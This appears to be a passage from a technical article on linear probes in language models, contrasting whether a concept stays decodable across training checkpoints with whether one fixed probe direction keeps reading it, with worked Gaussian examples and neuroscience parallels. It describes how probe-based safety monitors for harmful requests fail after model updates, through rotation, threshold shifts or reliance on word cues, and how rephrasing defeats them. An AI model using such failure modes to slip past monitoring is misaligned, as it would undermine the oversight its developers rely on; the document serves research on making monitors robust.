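# Whether a Concept Stays Readable and Whether the Same Direction Keeps Reading It During Language Model Training

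## Probes, directions and checkpoints

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. To make each prediction, the network computes long lists of numbers. These numbers often carry information that the output does not show, such as whether a statement in the text is true or whether a user is asking for something harmful. A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers fit to these numbers to detect one such concept. Probes are attractive as monitors because they take little compute to run and can flag a request before the model starts to answer. However, developers keep training their models, and training changes the numbers that a probe takes as input. A probe that works on one version of a model may fail on a later one, either because the numbers no longer carry the concept or because they now represent it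 differently.

### Activations and the residual stream

Almost all the models in this literature are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how they work. The model first turns each token into a vector, called its embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks, usually called layers, each with an attention module followed by a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Attention moves information between token positions, while the MLP transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last block, the model converts the vector at each position into a score for every possible next token.

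No block replaces the vector that it receives. Each one computes something from the vector and adds the result back, so that a running total travels up through the model. Elhage and colleagues call this total the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, write the step at block ℓ as

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1)) + MLP(h′), where h′ = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1)),

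leaving out the normalisation that keeps the numbers in a workable range. Applied repeatedly, the equation makes h(ℓ) the sum of the original embedding and everything that the first ℓ blocks have added to it.

An activation is the vector h at one layer and one token position for one input. The open model OLMo 2 7B has 32 blocks and a width of 4,096 (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, 2025), so a ten-token sentence yields 320 activations of 4,096 numbers each. A probe typically uses only one of them. Many experimenters take the last token because attention in these models draws only on earlier positions, so only the last position has access to the whole text. The exact choice of layer may matter less, since neighbouring layers have very similar states (Song, Li and colleagues, *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, 2026).

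The individual coordinates of the residual stream have no fixed meaning. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the entire space, and every matrix that interacts with it to match, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. A concept's location in that space therefore depends on the particular set of weights. Training does not normally rotate the whole space, because each step changes the weights only a little, but the training objective does not penalise rotation.

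### Fitting and testing a linear probe

Barez and colleagues define a concept as "a distinct, reusable unit of information or knowledge" that one can identify across different contexts. In a probing experiment the concept is, in effect, whatever separates two piles of labelled text: true statements and false ones, or harmful requests and harmless ones. The probe gives each activation a score

z = w·h + b = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b,

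with one weight for each of the d coordinates and a single offset b. If z is above zero, the probe labels the input positive. Geometrically, the probe cuts the activation space in two with a flat boundary. The vector w stands perpendicular to that boundary, and b sets how far the boundary lies from the origin.

Logistic regression is the usual way to find w and b. It converts the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and chooses the weights that maximize the probability of the correct labels, minus a penalty for large weights. The language model itself stays fixed. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) uses a typical recipe to train probes that score claims as real or not. It runs 1,600 statements from four datasets through the unmodified model and collects the last-token activation at layers at least 40% of the way up. It then rescales each coordinate to mean zero and variance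 one and fits a logistic regression with a strong penalty. The rescaling becomes part of the probe. A weight v on a rescaled coordinate with standard deviation s is a weight v/s on the raw coordinate, so recomputing the means and standard deviations on a later model changes the probe even if v stays the same.

A probe's accuracy on the examples used to fit it proves very little. In a model of width 5,120, the probe has 5,120 weights, so some flat boundary will perfectly separate 1,600 examples in general position even if their labels are random. Researchers therefore test the probe on held-out data, meaning labelled examples not used in the fit. The choice of layer also needs a held-out check. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* selected layers using scores on their own training data, so it also tests the selected layers on held-out data.

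A random held-out split still shares its vocabulary and style with the training examples, so a probe can do well on it by detecting particular words. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) uses a stricter split that leaves out whole grammatical constructions, and compares the probe with predictions made from single words alone. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes for harmful requests clearly beat keyword matching on prompts designed to defeat it. On an independent set of prompts, much of that advantage disappeared, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that merely sounded harmful.

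Papers on this topic commonly report two scores, accuracy and AUC (also written AUROC). Accuracy is the share of examples that the probe labels correctly at a given threshold. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so it doesn't depend on a threshold. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is a perfect ordering. Suppose that four harmful requests score 1, 2, 3 and 4, and four harmless ones score −4, −3, −2 and −1. With the threshold at zero, accuracy is 100% and AUC is 1. If further training of the model adds 5 to every score, all eight requests score above zero. The probe then labels them all harmful, and accuracy falls to 50%. AUC remains 1 because every harmful request still scores higher than every harmless one.

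Accuracy and AUC can differ even on a single unchanged model. The harmfulness probes in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) average about 0.9 in accuracy and about 0.97 in AUC. Something close to the invented example occurred in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026). Refitting a probe after a model update changed its AUC by a median within 0.01 in either direction, but the old threshold missed its target for false positives, the share of harmless inputs that a monitor flags. A reader who saw only the AUC would have missed this problem.

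### From a probe to a direction

Changing b shifts every score by the same amount, and multiplying w by a positive number scales the differences between scores by the same factor. Neither changes the order of the examples, so the AUC of a linear probe depends only on the direction of w. Researchers use "concept direction" to mean a vector in activation space, regardless of its length, along which positive examples tend to lie further out than negative ones. Barez and colleagues note that models sometimes encode human-interpretable concepts as linear directions and sometimes as curved, low-dimensional surfaces, so some concepts may have no single direction.

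The weights of a logistic regression supply one such direction. The other common choice is the mean-difference direction, which is the average activation of the positive examples minus the average activation of the negative examples. Computing it requires no search, and the subtraction removes any offset that all the activations share. Song and colleagues rely on the same property when they subtract the mean activation of other documents from that of a single document.

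The mean difference and logistic regression can give different directions. In a two-coordinate example, harmful requests average 2 units higher than harmless ones on both coordinates, and the variance within each class is 1 on the first coordinate and 4 on the second. The mean-difference direction is (2, 2), which weights the coordinates equally. If the scatter is normally distributed and independent across coordinates, the best linear classifier divides each difference by its variance, giving (2, 0.5), which relies mostly on the less noisy coordinate. Logistic regression approaches that direction given enough data and a light penalty. With a very heavy penalty and equally large classes, it instead approaches the mean difference of its inputs. The two directions in this example are about 31 degrees apart, but their AUCs are similar, at about 0.90 for the mean difference and 0.94 for the best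 linear classifier.

So two directions can differ noticeably and both read the concept well, even on one fixed model. This makes the angle between directions found at two points in training hard to interpret unless the same method and penalty produced both.

A good score also does not show that the model uses the direction. Barez and colleagues class probes as correlational tools and reserve the word "feature" for a structure that both predicts a concept and changes the related behaviour when an experimenter manipulates it. In their example, researchers have found a direction in the residual stream that can steer a model towards or away from refusing requests, but this does not imply that the direction is the model's only representation of refusal, or a complete one.

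### Checkpoints and the stages of training

At each training step, the model processes a batch of text and the training algorithm adjusts the weights slightly. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights that the developers save at one of these steps. Anyone with checkpoints from different points in training can run the same sentences through each one and collect the activations.

Developers train a model in stages that differ in data and objective. Pretraining, the first and by far the longest stage, teaches the model to predict the next token, using hundreds of billions or trillions of tokens, mostly from the web. Continued training keeps the same objective but uses new data, usually chosen to add knowledge or a skill. Walsh and colleagues describe one such stage, which they call mid-training, that takes 5–10% of the computation for OLMo 2. It concentrates on high-quality web text and mathematics,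 while the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the model's weights, falls to zero.

Post-training then turns the resulting base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example responses to prompts. Many developers follow this with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of better and worse responses. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own responses, and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. The reward often comes from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct.

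The stages are less distinct than their names suggest. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that they put instruction data and written-out reasoning into the midtraining mix to prepare the model for post-training. A "base" model trained this way has already seen text that resembles an assistant's responses.

Many developers release only a finished model, sometimes with its base version, so experiments on probes during pretraining depend on a few public suites. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released the 16 *Pythia* models for this sort of study. They trained models of eight sizes, once each on the Pile, a public collection of English text, and once each on a version of the Pile without near-duplicates. All models trained on the same version saw the same data in the same order. Each model has 154 checkpoints: one at initialisation, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and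 so on up to 512, and one every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000. The ten early checkpoints let researchers study changes within the first thousand steps, which cover about 2.1 billion tokens.

OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, both from the Allen Institute for AI, are larger and more recent, and their releases continue through post-training.

| Suite | Sizes (parameters) | Blocks × width | Pretraining tokens | Public weights | Source |
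|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70M to 12B | 6 × 512 to 36 × 5,120 | about 300 billion | 154 checkpoints per model, pretraining only | Biderman and colleagues |
| OLMo 2 | 7B, 13B, 32B | 32 × 4,096; 40 × 5,120; 64 × 5,120 | 3.9, 5 and 6.06 trillion | thousands of intermediate checkpoints, plus post-trained models | Walsh and colleagues |
| OLMo 3 | 7B, 32B | 64 × 5,120 for the 32B model | 5.93 and 5.5 trillion | checkpoints from every stage | Ettinger and colleagues |

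*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) gives the width of the OLMo 3 32B model and uses OLMo 3 in its experiment because the weights of every training stage are public. After pretraining, OLMo 3 trains on 100 billion tokens of midtraining data and then on 50 billion (7B) or 100 billion (32B) tokens of long documents. The developers make a reasoning version, Think, and a chat version, Instruct, from the base model, using SFT, DPO and RL for each. They make a third version, RL-Zero, by applying RL directly to the base model, which lets researchers study RL without fine-tuning in between.

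The released OLMo 2 base models are averages of several mid-training runs, which complicates comparisons across training stages. The 7B model averages three runs, each with the data in a different random order, and the 13B and 32B models average four. The released weights therefore do not lie on any single training path, and a change between the last pretraining checkpoint and the released model reflects the averaging as well as the additional training.

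Other suites vary the random seed or the architecture. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) use nine additional runs of each of the smaller Pythia sizes, with different random seeds from the originals. They also trained 18 small models with 73 checkpoints each, including models with two non-transformer architectures. Repeated runs help to separate the general effects of training from the accidents of a single run.

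Probing studies already use these suites. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) tracks the AUC of a truth probe over the pretraining of Pythia-6.9B. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) tracks the error of a truth probe on OLMo 3 7B, which falls from 0.286 after 10,000 steps to 0.151 at the end of the first pretraining stage. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) measures the angles between probe directions from the base, SFT, DPO and Think versions of OLMo 3.

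Requests for harmful content are the most practical case. In *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026), a linear probe can identify them before the model begins to answer, with an AUC above 0.9 on held-out data. Suppose that a company fits such a probe to its chat model, sets a threshold and uses the probe as a monitor. It then fine-tunes the model on new conversations and runs another round of reinforcement learning. After each update, the company needs to know whether any linear probe can still read the concept and whether the old probe still does. Published results provide no simple rule. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, a probe from the base model kept a similar AUC on two later versions, but in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026), the old probes lost performance that retrained ones mostly recovered.

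## The two claims and how they differ

Suppose a team fits a linear probe for truth at each of twenty checkpoints, and every probe works. The team can conclude that each checkpoint has some direction that separates true statements from false ones. But the twenty directions could be unrelated to one another, so this result doesn't establish that the model keeps the same truth direction throughout training.

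### One vector for each checkpoint or one for all

Write h_c(x) for the activation that checkpoint c computes for input x, at a fixed layer and token position. A vector w reads the concept at c if the scores w·h_c(x) meet an agreed standard there, such as an AUC of 0.9 on held-out examples. The two claims then differ only in the order of their quantifiers:

- Decodability throughout training: for every checkpoint c, there is a vector w_c that reads the concept at c.
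- Direction identity: there is a vector w that reads the concept at every checkpoint c.

Direction identity implies decodability, because the shared vector w can serve as w_c at each checkpoint. The reverse does not hold, because each checkpoint may have a vector that reads the concept even if no single vector reads it at all of them. The implication is only about which vectors exist, and a fitting procedure may not find them. With few labelled examples, a refitted probe can score below a good shared vector because the refit is noisy.

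Both claims depend on the standard for counting a concept as readable and on the set of checkpoints. Adding a checkpoint can make direction identity harder to satisfy but never easier, because the same vector must also read the concept at that checkpoint. With a single checkpoint, the two claims are equivalent. A claim that "the direction persists" is therefore incomplete without the range of training and the score.

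In a small linear model, a concept can stay just as decodable while the direction that used to read it stops working. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) studies networks with two linear layers, which compute a hidden activation h = W₁x and an output W₂h. For any invertible matrix Q, W₁ can be replaced with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹. As with a rotation of the residual stream, the output stays the same, but the hidden activation becomes Qh. If w read a concept from h, the vector (Q⁻¹)ᵀw gives exactly the same scores on Qh, so the concept is still as decodable as before. The old probe now computes w·Qh, and a suitable Q can make that score uninformative.

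Braun and colleagues also moved a network's weights at random among settings that all solve its task equally well. A linear decoder fitted to the initial hidden activations quickly got worse, although the network's function did not change. Even among the solutions with the smallest weights, the hidden activations can still differ, but only by a rotation or reflection. These results show what can happen, but they do not predict how far ordinary training will move a direction, because the analysis assumes no particular learning algorithm.

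In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) draw a similar-sounding distinction for a model that controls a robot from camera images and a written instruction. They call a signal weakly decodable if a probe can read it on inputs like those in the probe's training data, and strongly decodable if the same probe, without retraining, still responds correctly when they alter the inputs but not the model. One of their probes explained 95% of the variance in task progress, yet its output barely changed when they swapped the object named in the instruction. Direction identity differs from strong decodability because it holds the inputs fixed and changes the model, so a probe can pass either test and fail the other.

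### How much has to stay the same

"The same direction" can mean at least three things. The least demanding is a shared ranking, in which one vector w scores positive examples above negative ones at every checkpoint, but the user may need to set a new threshold each time. AUC measures this ranking. A monitor that runs unattended also needs a shared threshold, so that the same w and offset b give correct labels throughout.

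The remaining version of the claim is that a fixed method finds the same direction at every checkpoint. To test this, researchers can compute the mean-difference direction at each checkpoint, scale it to length one, and compare the unit vectors. They usually use cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two vectors point the same way.

These versions cannot all be ordered from weakest to strongest. If the recipe returns the same unit vector throughout training and that vector always reads the concept, there is a shared ranking but there may be no shared threshold. One probe can also keep working with its original threshold while the refitted vectors rotate away from its direction. Simple examples with known distributions show both possibilities.

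### A direction that rotates

In a simple example, activations follow a Gaussian distribution with variance one in every direction, centered at 2u for harmful requests and −2u for harmless ones, where u is a unit vector. The two classes are equally common. The best probe projects each activation onto u to get a score and sets its threshold at zero. It labels a request correctly with probability Φ(2), or 97.7%, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The difference between a random harmful score and a random harmless one has mean 4 and standard deviation √2, so the AUC is Φ(4/√2), or 0.998.

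If training rotates u by an angle θ and changes nothing else, a refitted probe follows the new direction and still scores 97.7%. The frozen probe still measures along the old direction, where the class means are now at ±2 cos θ and the scatter is as wide as before. Its accuracy is therefore Φ(2 cos θ), which is 95.8% at 30 degrees, 84.1% at 60 degrees and 50% at 90 degrees. Accuracy falls by about 2 percentage points over the first 30 degrees and by 34 over the last 30, because cos θ falls slowly when θ is near zero and much faster as θ approaches 90 degrees.

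*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* derives the same relation in terms of the class separation d′, the distance between the class means divided by the spread. A frozen probe keeps a fraction cos θ of d′, and the AUC is Φ(d′/√2). The paper uses this formula as a reference point, without claiming that its own activations have the shape the formula assumes. It reports rotations of 17 to 35 degrees after distillation and instruction tuning, for which the formula predicts only a modest loss.

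The formula gives the share of the available separation that the frozen probe captures, but training can also change how much separation is available. Suppose the old difference between the classes stays in place and training adds an equal difference along a perpendicular direction v. The class means become ±(2u + 2v), the mean-difference direction turns by 45 degrees, and a refitted probe scores 99.8%. The frozen probe still scores 97.7% with its original threshold. A 45-degree rotation with no added separation would have cut its score to 92.1%.

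So this model has a shared ranking and a shared threshold but not the same unit vector. The frozen probe scores as well as it did before, but the refitted probe has improved, which leaves a transfer gap of two percentage points. Checking whether the frozen probe has deteriorated therefore requires comparing its score with its own earlier score as well as with the refitted probe's.

### A shared vector that both frozen probes miss

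In a pure rotation of 90 degrees, the concept lies along u₁ at one checkpoint and along a perpendicular vector u₂ at the other. A probe trained at either checkpoint performs at chance on the other, which seems to clearly refute the claim that the same direction keeps reading the concept.

However, the vector (u₁ + u₂)/√2 makes an angle of 45 degrees with both u₁ and u₂. With its threshold at zero, it scores Φ(√2), or 92.1%, at both checkpoints. Given enough data, a pooled probe will find this vector, because the mean difference of the combined activations points along u₁ + u₂. Direction identity therefore holds here if the standard is 90% accuracy, but not if it is 95%.

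A frozen probe's success is therefore more conclusive than its failure. If the probe succeeds at every checkpoint tested, its weight vector is the shared vector for those checkpoints. If it fails, only that vector is ruled out, and another might still work. The table gives the scores for two checkpoints at a range of angles; a refitted probe would score 97.7% in every row.

| Rotation between the checkpoints | Frozen probe, accuracy | Frozen probe, AUC | Best single probe, accuracy at both checkpoints |
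|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 97.7% | 0.998 | 97.7% |
| 30° | 95.8% | 0.993 | 97.3% |
| 60° | 84.1% | 0.921 | 95.8% |
| 90° | 50.0% | 0.500 | 92.1% |
| 120° | 15.9% | 0.079 | 84.1% |
| 150° | 4.2% | 0.007 | 69.8% |
| 180° | 2.3% | 0.002 | 50.0% |

At 120 degrees, the frozen probe is wrong far more often than it is right, but a compromise vector labels 84.1% of the requests correctly at each checkpoint.

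The compromise gets worse with more checkpoints. If K checkpoints have mutually perpendicular directions, the best shared vector has a cosine of 1/√K with each of them and an accuracy of Φ(2/√K). That accuracy is 84.1% for four checkpoints and 69.1% for sixteen, and it would be about 56% for all 154 checkpoints of a Pythia model.

A good pooled score over a few checkpoints is thus weak evidence that training has preserved the concept's direction. A pooled probe can score 92.1% across two checkpoints whose directions are unrelated, and 99.8% if the classes are twice as far apart, with means at ±4. The probe's score should be compared with the score it could reach if the directions were unrelated, given the same number of checkpoints and the same class separation.

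### A direction that reverses

In the last row of the table, training has turned u into −u, so positive examples now lie where negative ones used to be. The concept is as decodable as before, and a refitted probe scores 97.7%, but no shared vector exists. Any probe's accuracies at the two checkpoints add up to 100%, so a probe that does better than chance at one does worse than chance at the other.

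This counts as a change of direction under the definition used here, which requires the same vector, including its sign. The concept still varies along the same line through the activation space, and multiplying the old scores by −1 would repair the probe. Without that correction, a monitor would flag the harmless requests and pass the harmful ones. The failure is easy to recognise, since an AUC of 0.002 is far below chance.

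With two checkpoints and pure rotation, a shared vector exists unless the direction reverses exactly. With three checkpoints, there may be no shared vector even without a reversal. For example, three directions u₁, u₂ and u₃ in a plane, at 120 degrees to one another, sum to zero. For any vector w, the products w·u₁, w·u₂ and w·u₃ must then also sum to zero, so they cannot all be positive. Yet each pair of checkpoints has a shared vector that scores 84.1%, so testing checkpoints two at a time can make it look as if all three share a vector when they don't.

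Averages over checkpoints can also mislead. If the direction is u at two checkpoints and −u at a third, a pooled probe learns u and scores 97.7%, 97.7% and 2.3%. The mean of 65.9% could be mistaken for mediocre performance at all three. Direction identity is a claim about every checkpoint, so the lowest score is the relevant one.

### A shift that leaves the ranking intact

Training can also move both classes together. If it adds 2u to every activation, harmful requests now centre on 4u and harmless ones on zero. The scatter and the difference between the class means do not change, so the mean-difference method returns the same unit vector and the frozen probe's AUC is still 0.998.

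But the old threshold now runs through the middle of the harmless class, so the probe flags half of the harmless requests, up from 2.3%, while still catching almost every harmful one. Accuracy drops to 75%. Moving the threshold from 0 to 2 restores it to 97.7% without changing w.

If one threshold must serve both checkpoints, the best choice is 1, which gives 92.0% at each. A single w and b can therefore meet a 90% standard here, even though the original probe does not. The frozen vector and offset are not the only candidates for a shared direction and offset.

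Real updates can produce this pattern, which *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* classifies as "calibration-only" damage. The paper also cites work on compressed models that kept the probe's weights but re-centred its inputs on the new model's mean activation. On that work's headline layers, this reversed most of the drop in the share of positives caught at the fixed threshold. In the invented example, re-centring would remove the whole error if the mix of harmful and harmless requests stayed the same.

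Actual training can combine all of these changes and also make the concept less readable. For example, in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), a frozen probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714 during reinforcement learning, while the score of refitted probes fell to 0.792.

### The same problem in neuroscience

Neuroscientists encountered this distinction earlier, when they trained classifiers on brain recordings. Fitting a separate classifier at each moment shows when the brain carries some piece of information, but not whether the pattern of activity stays the same. *Characterizing the dynamics of mental representations* (King and Dehaene, 2014) describes a method that tests this, called temporal generalization. Researchers train a classifier at each time point and test it at every other time point. The results fill a square grid, with training times down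 the side and test times along the top.

The diagonal of the grid corresponds to refitted probes, and each row to one frozen probe. King and Dehaene simulated a process that persists, a chain of different processes, and a process that stops and later returns. All three looked alike on the diagonal and differed only in the full grid. Brain recordings of people hearing an unexpected sound matched the chain. Classifiers could detect the sound from about 100 to 400 milliseconds after it began, but each one worked only around the time point it was trained on.

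The grids also contain counterparts to the reversal and the shift. King and Dehaene cite an experiment in which a classifier trained to read an image's position from brain activity at the image's onset performed below chance when the image disappeared. They interpret this as the same pattern with reversed polarity and list the cause of such reversals as an open question. They recommend AUC over accuracy because a classifier tested at a different time from its training may put every trial in the same class, which a large enough shift would cause.

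Failed transfer in these grids needs the same caution as a failed frozen probe. *The Human Brain Encodes a Chronicle of Visual Events at Each Instant* suggests that two working decoders depend on significantly different populations of neurons when transfer fails in both directions. But perpendicular directions can use the same neurons. For example, the weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) on two neurons are perpendicular, and both use both neurons. A code can also return after an interval. In *Rotation-tolerant representations elucidate the time-course of high-level object processing*, classifiers did not transfer between two peaks in decoding at around 120 and 200 milliseconds, but there was some evidence of transfer from the first peak to a window at 350 to 500 milliseconds. A frozen probe that fails at the next checkpoint might likewise work again at a later one, so we can't predict from the order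 of checkpoints where it will fail.

These experiments cover fractions of a second, during which the brain's wiring hardly changes. Research on representational drift is closer to a model in training, because it follows the same neurons over days and weeks. *Stable task information from an unstable neural population* (Rule, Loback and colleagues, 2020) analysed recordings from mice that repeatedly ran a virtual maze they had already learned. Earlier analysis of the data had found that 60% of neurons with strong location tuning changed that tuning within two weeks, although the animals' behaviour remained stable.

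Rule and colleagues fitted a linear decoder to each day's activity to recover the animal's position, speed and heading. Decoders from one day did worse on other days, and the error grew with the number of days in between. They then fitted one decoder to several days together, the equivalent of a pooled probe. It recovered the same variables in all four mice, slightly but significantly less accurately than single-day decoders. Their explanation is that many different weight vectors work well on any one day, and the sets of good vectors for different days overlap, even though the best vector for each day moves.

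A pooled decoder can work to some extent even when the days' codes are unrelated, so they also compared this result with controls. When they shuffled the identities of the neurons, which makes the days' codes unrelated, the pooled decoder did worse than on the real data. It also did worse on synthetic data that drifted at random. The drift in the mice had therefore preserved more of a common readout than expected by chance. Studies that fit pooled probes to model checkpoints need a comparable control.

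Rule and colleagues also tried a compromise between one fixed decoder and a new one each day. They fitted decoders for all the days together and penalised changes in the weights from one day to the next. Weight changes of about 12% to 25% per session were enough to match the single-day decoders. Micou and O'Leary (2026), in *Statistics of cortical representational drift can enable robust readout*, add that the best way to update a decoder depends on how the drift occurs. When a few cells change abruptly and the rest stay the same, an adaptive decoder can use that pattern to remain more stable than it could if small changes were spread across the whole population.

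## What a steadily accurate refitted probe shows

If refitted probes score well on held-out examples at every checkpoint, the concept has stayed decodable on that dataset. This does not show that the model learned the concept early and kept it. Some probes score almost as well on a model with random weights, so a steadily high score may come from the wording of the examples.

### Word cues in an untrained model

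Before training, a model's token embeddings are random vectors. In a space with thousands of dimensions, random vectors are nearly perpendicular, so a probe can detect one token's vector with little interference from the rest.

A simplified untrained model makes the consequence clear. Suppose that the activation h for a prompt is just the average of its token embeddings, and that the embeddings have length one and are exactly perpendicular. Let p(t) be the average share of token t in the harmful training prompts and q(t) its average share in the harmless ones. The mean-difference direction is then

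w = Σ (p(t) − q(t)) e(t),

where e(t) is the embedding of token t and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The score w·h of a new prompt is the average of p(t) − q(t) over its tokens. So the probe simply counts words, and each word raises the score if it was more common in the harmful training prompts. A real transformer at initialisation is messier, but its attention modules still average fairly evenly over earlier tokens, so the last position receives a blurred version of the same counts.

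Training does not remove these cues. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026), linear probes could identify the input token very accurately from activations in the earliest layers. A probe could therefore rely on the same words at every checkpoint.

### Harmfulness in OLMo 3 7B

Maruyama and Pace found a pattern of this kind and described it in a LessWrong post that they present as exploratory. They used 39 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B: 28 from the first pretraining stage, including initialisation, seven from the midtraining and long-document stages, and the base, SFT, DPO and Instruct models. Their harmful prompts came from the BeaverTails dataset and covered seven categories: discrimination, drug abuse, financial crime, hate speech, non-violent crime, privacy violation and violence. The harmless prompts came from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions.

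For each category and checkpoint, they computed a mean-difference direction from 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts and tested it on about 150 of each. They also tested old directions on later checkpoints and used some directions for steering. All the activations came from layer 15, where the direction for harm in general had its highest AUC in the Instruct model. That choice favours the finished model, so it is unlikely to explain good scores at early checkpoints.

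On held-out prompts from the same two datasets, AUC was about 0.9 or more near initialisation and stayed close to 1 throughout training, with almost identical curves for the seven categories. Maruyama and Pace suspected that the directions were detecting words typical of each category, so they had a language model reword the test prompts without changing their meaning. On the reworded prompts, AUC at early checkpoints fell to roughly 0.6 to 0.8 in some categories.

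For violence and privacy, AUC stayed close to its maximum of 1 even at initialisation. A model with random weights has learned nothing about violence, so the probe must have used some other cue that remained in the rewritten prompts. The rewriting may have introduced this cue, because only the instructions for the harmful prompts asked for the same average length and punctuation as the training prompts.

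*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested probes for harmful requests in finished models. The probes scored above 98% on held-out data, but a simple classifier based on word counts mostly scored above 95% too. The study then used GPT-4o to replace the harmful content in harmful prompts while keeping the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes labelled only 8% to 37% of these cleaned prompts as harmless. When GPT-4o also rephrased the cleaned prompts, 83% to 100% were labelled harmless, which suggests that the probes had been responding to the form of the request.

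Each of those test sets contains only one class, so a shift in all the scores could have caused part of the failure. Maruyama and Pace avoided this by pairing the cleaned prompts with the original harmful ones and reporting AUC. AUC was near chance at initialisation (about 0.5 to 0.7 in an earlier draft) and then rose fairly steadily over training, which is better evidence of learning than the flat curve from the original test. But when they used the rephrased prompts as the harmless class, early scores were high again. Rephrasing only the harmless prompts had created a new style difference between the classes.

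They found a different curve for another concept, the truth of statements about cities, where AUC started well below the ceiling and rose during pretraining. True and false statements of this kind probably share most of their words, which would leave a word-counting probe with little to use. Maruyama and Pace likewise suspect that the datasets explain the difference more than the concepts do, but they did not test the truth directions on a separately constructed dataset.

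### Why a wide random network makes many targets readable

A random network can also make a concept readable when it depends on a combination of inputs. Suppose two inputs a and b are each −1 or 1, and the concept is whether they are equal. No linear probe on a and b can separate the two cases. But the features max(0, a + b) and max(0, −a − b) add up to 2 when the inputs are equal and to 0 when they differ, so a linear probe on these features separates them perfectly. A random layer is unlikely to contain exactly these two features, but a wide one will contain enough similar features to build the same readout.

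Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) generalise this in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, using an older result about random features. Suppose that, as a random map gets wider, the inner products between its outputs approach a fixed measure of similarity between inputs, called a kernel. If the target belongs to the family of functions associated with that kernel, then for any error ε > 0 and any failure probability δ > 0, a wide enough map has a linear readout with mean squared error at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. This holds because such a target is a weighted average over all possible features, and a large random sample of features approximates that average.

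This is a claim about which readouts exist in the limit of large width, so it doesn't settle what happens at practical widths or with limited labelled data. Kutluozen and colleagues therefore ran a simulation in which they fed two random numbers through 256 fixed random cosine functions and then a small neural network. With random weights and a hidden width of only about 100, a linear probe recovered both numbers almost perfectly. A trained network could do no better on this test, so they propose additional measurements:

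- Reverse predictivity fits a linear map from the concept's values to the activations and measures the share of the activations' total variance that it explains.
- Spectral concentration asks whether the directions in which the activations vary most are linear functions of the concept.
- Out-of-distribution generalisation tests whether a probe fitted under one condition still works under another.

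In the simulation, reverse predictivity was about 0.2 for the wide random networks, 0.99 for a network trained with a penalty on large weights, and 0.78 for one trained without the penalty, although a probe read the numbers perfectly from both trained networks. The concept's share of the variance therefore depends on whether and how the network was trained.

Reverse predictivity can be low for a single concept in a wide model even when a probe reads the concept accurately. In the earlier example with class means at 2u and −2u, a probe labels 97.7% of the requests correctly. But if the activations have 4,096 dimensions, the label explains only 4/4,100 of their total variance, or 0.1%. Kutluozen and colleagues account for this by dividing the explained share by the largest share that any concept of the same dimension could explain. Here the largest share is 5/4,100, so the result is 80%.

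Their experiments on real networks used image models, not language models. A linear probe on DINOv3, a vision transformer, recovered the positions of people and animals in drawn scenes with an R² (the share of the target's variance explained) of 0.88. A probe on the same architecture with random weights scored 0.33 under the same penalty on the probe's weights, and 0.66 when they tuned the penalty. Training clearly helped, so the random-features argument does not explain the whole score at this width. But comparing against the untuned score of 0.33 would have exaggerated how much training added.

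Reverse predictivity was 0.18 for the trained model and 0.02 for the random one. A concept can be decodable even when this value is low, because a model can learn the concept and represent it in a direction with little variance. Testing the probe under new conditions is more relevant to whether the concept is decodable. Across two drawing styles, the correlation between predicted and actual positions was 0.65 for the trained model and 0.23 for the random one.

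### What can change after accuracy levels off

A probe's accuracy can improve during training, but it eventually reaches a ceiling and no longer reflects further change. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* proposes a second measurement. At each checkpoint and layer, it fits a probe on clean activations, then adds random noise to the test activations in increasing steps. The critical noise is the lowest level at which accuracy falls below 60%. A low value means that the concept's encoding is fragile, either because the classes lie close to the probe's decision boundary or because few directions carry the information.

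The main experiment covers 37 checkpoints from the first 36,000 pretraining steps of OLMo 2 1B. The probe distinguishes sentences that differ in one morally loaded word, such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". Its accuracy, averaged over layers, reached 94% by step 4,000 and was 95% at step 36,000. Over the same period, the average critical noise fell from 18.3 to 4.7, as if the encoding had become much more fragile.

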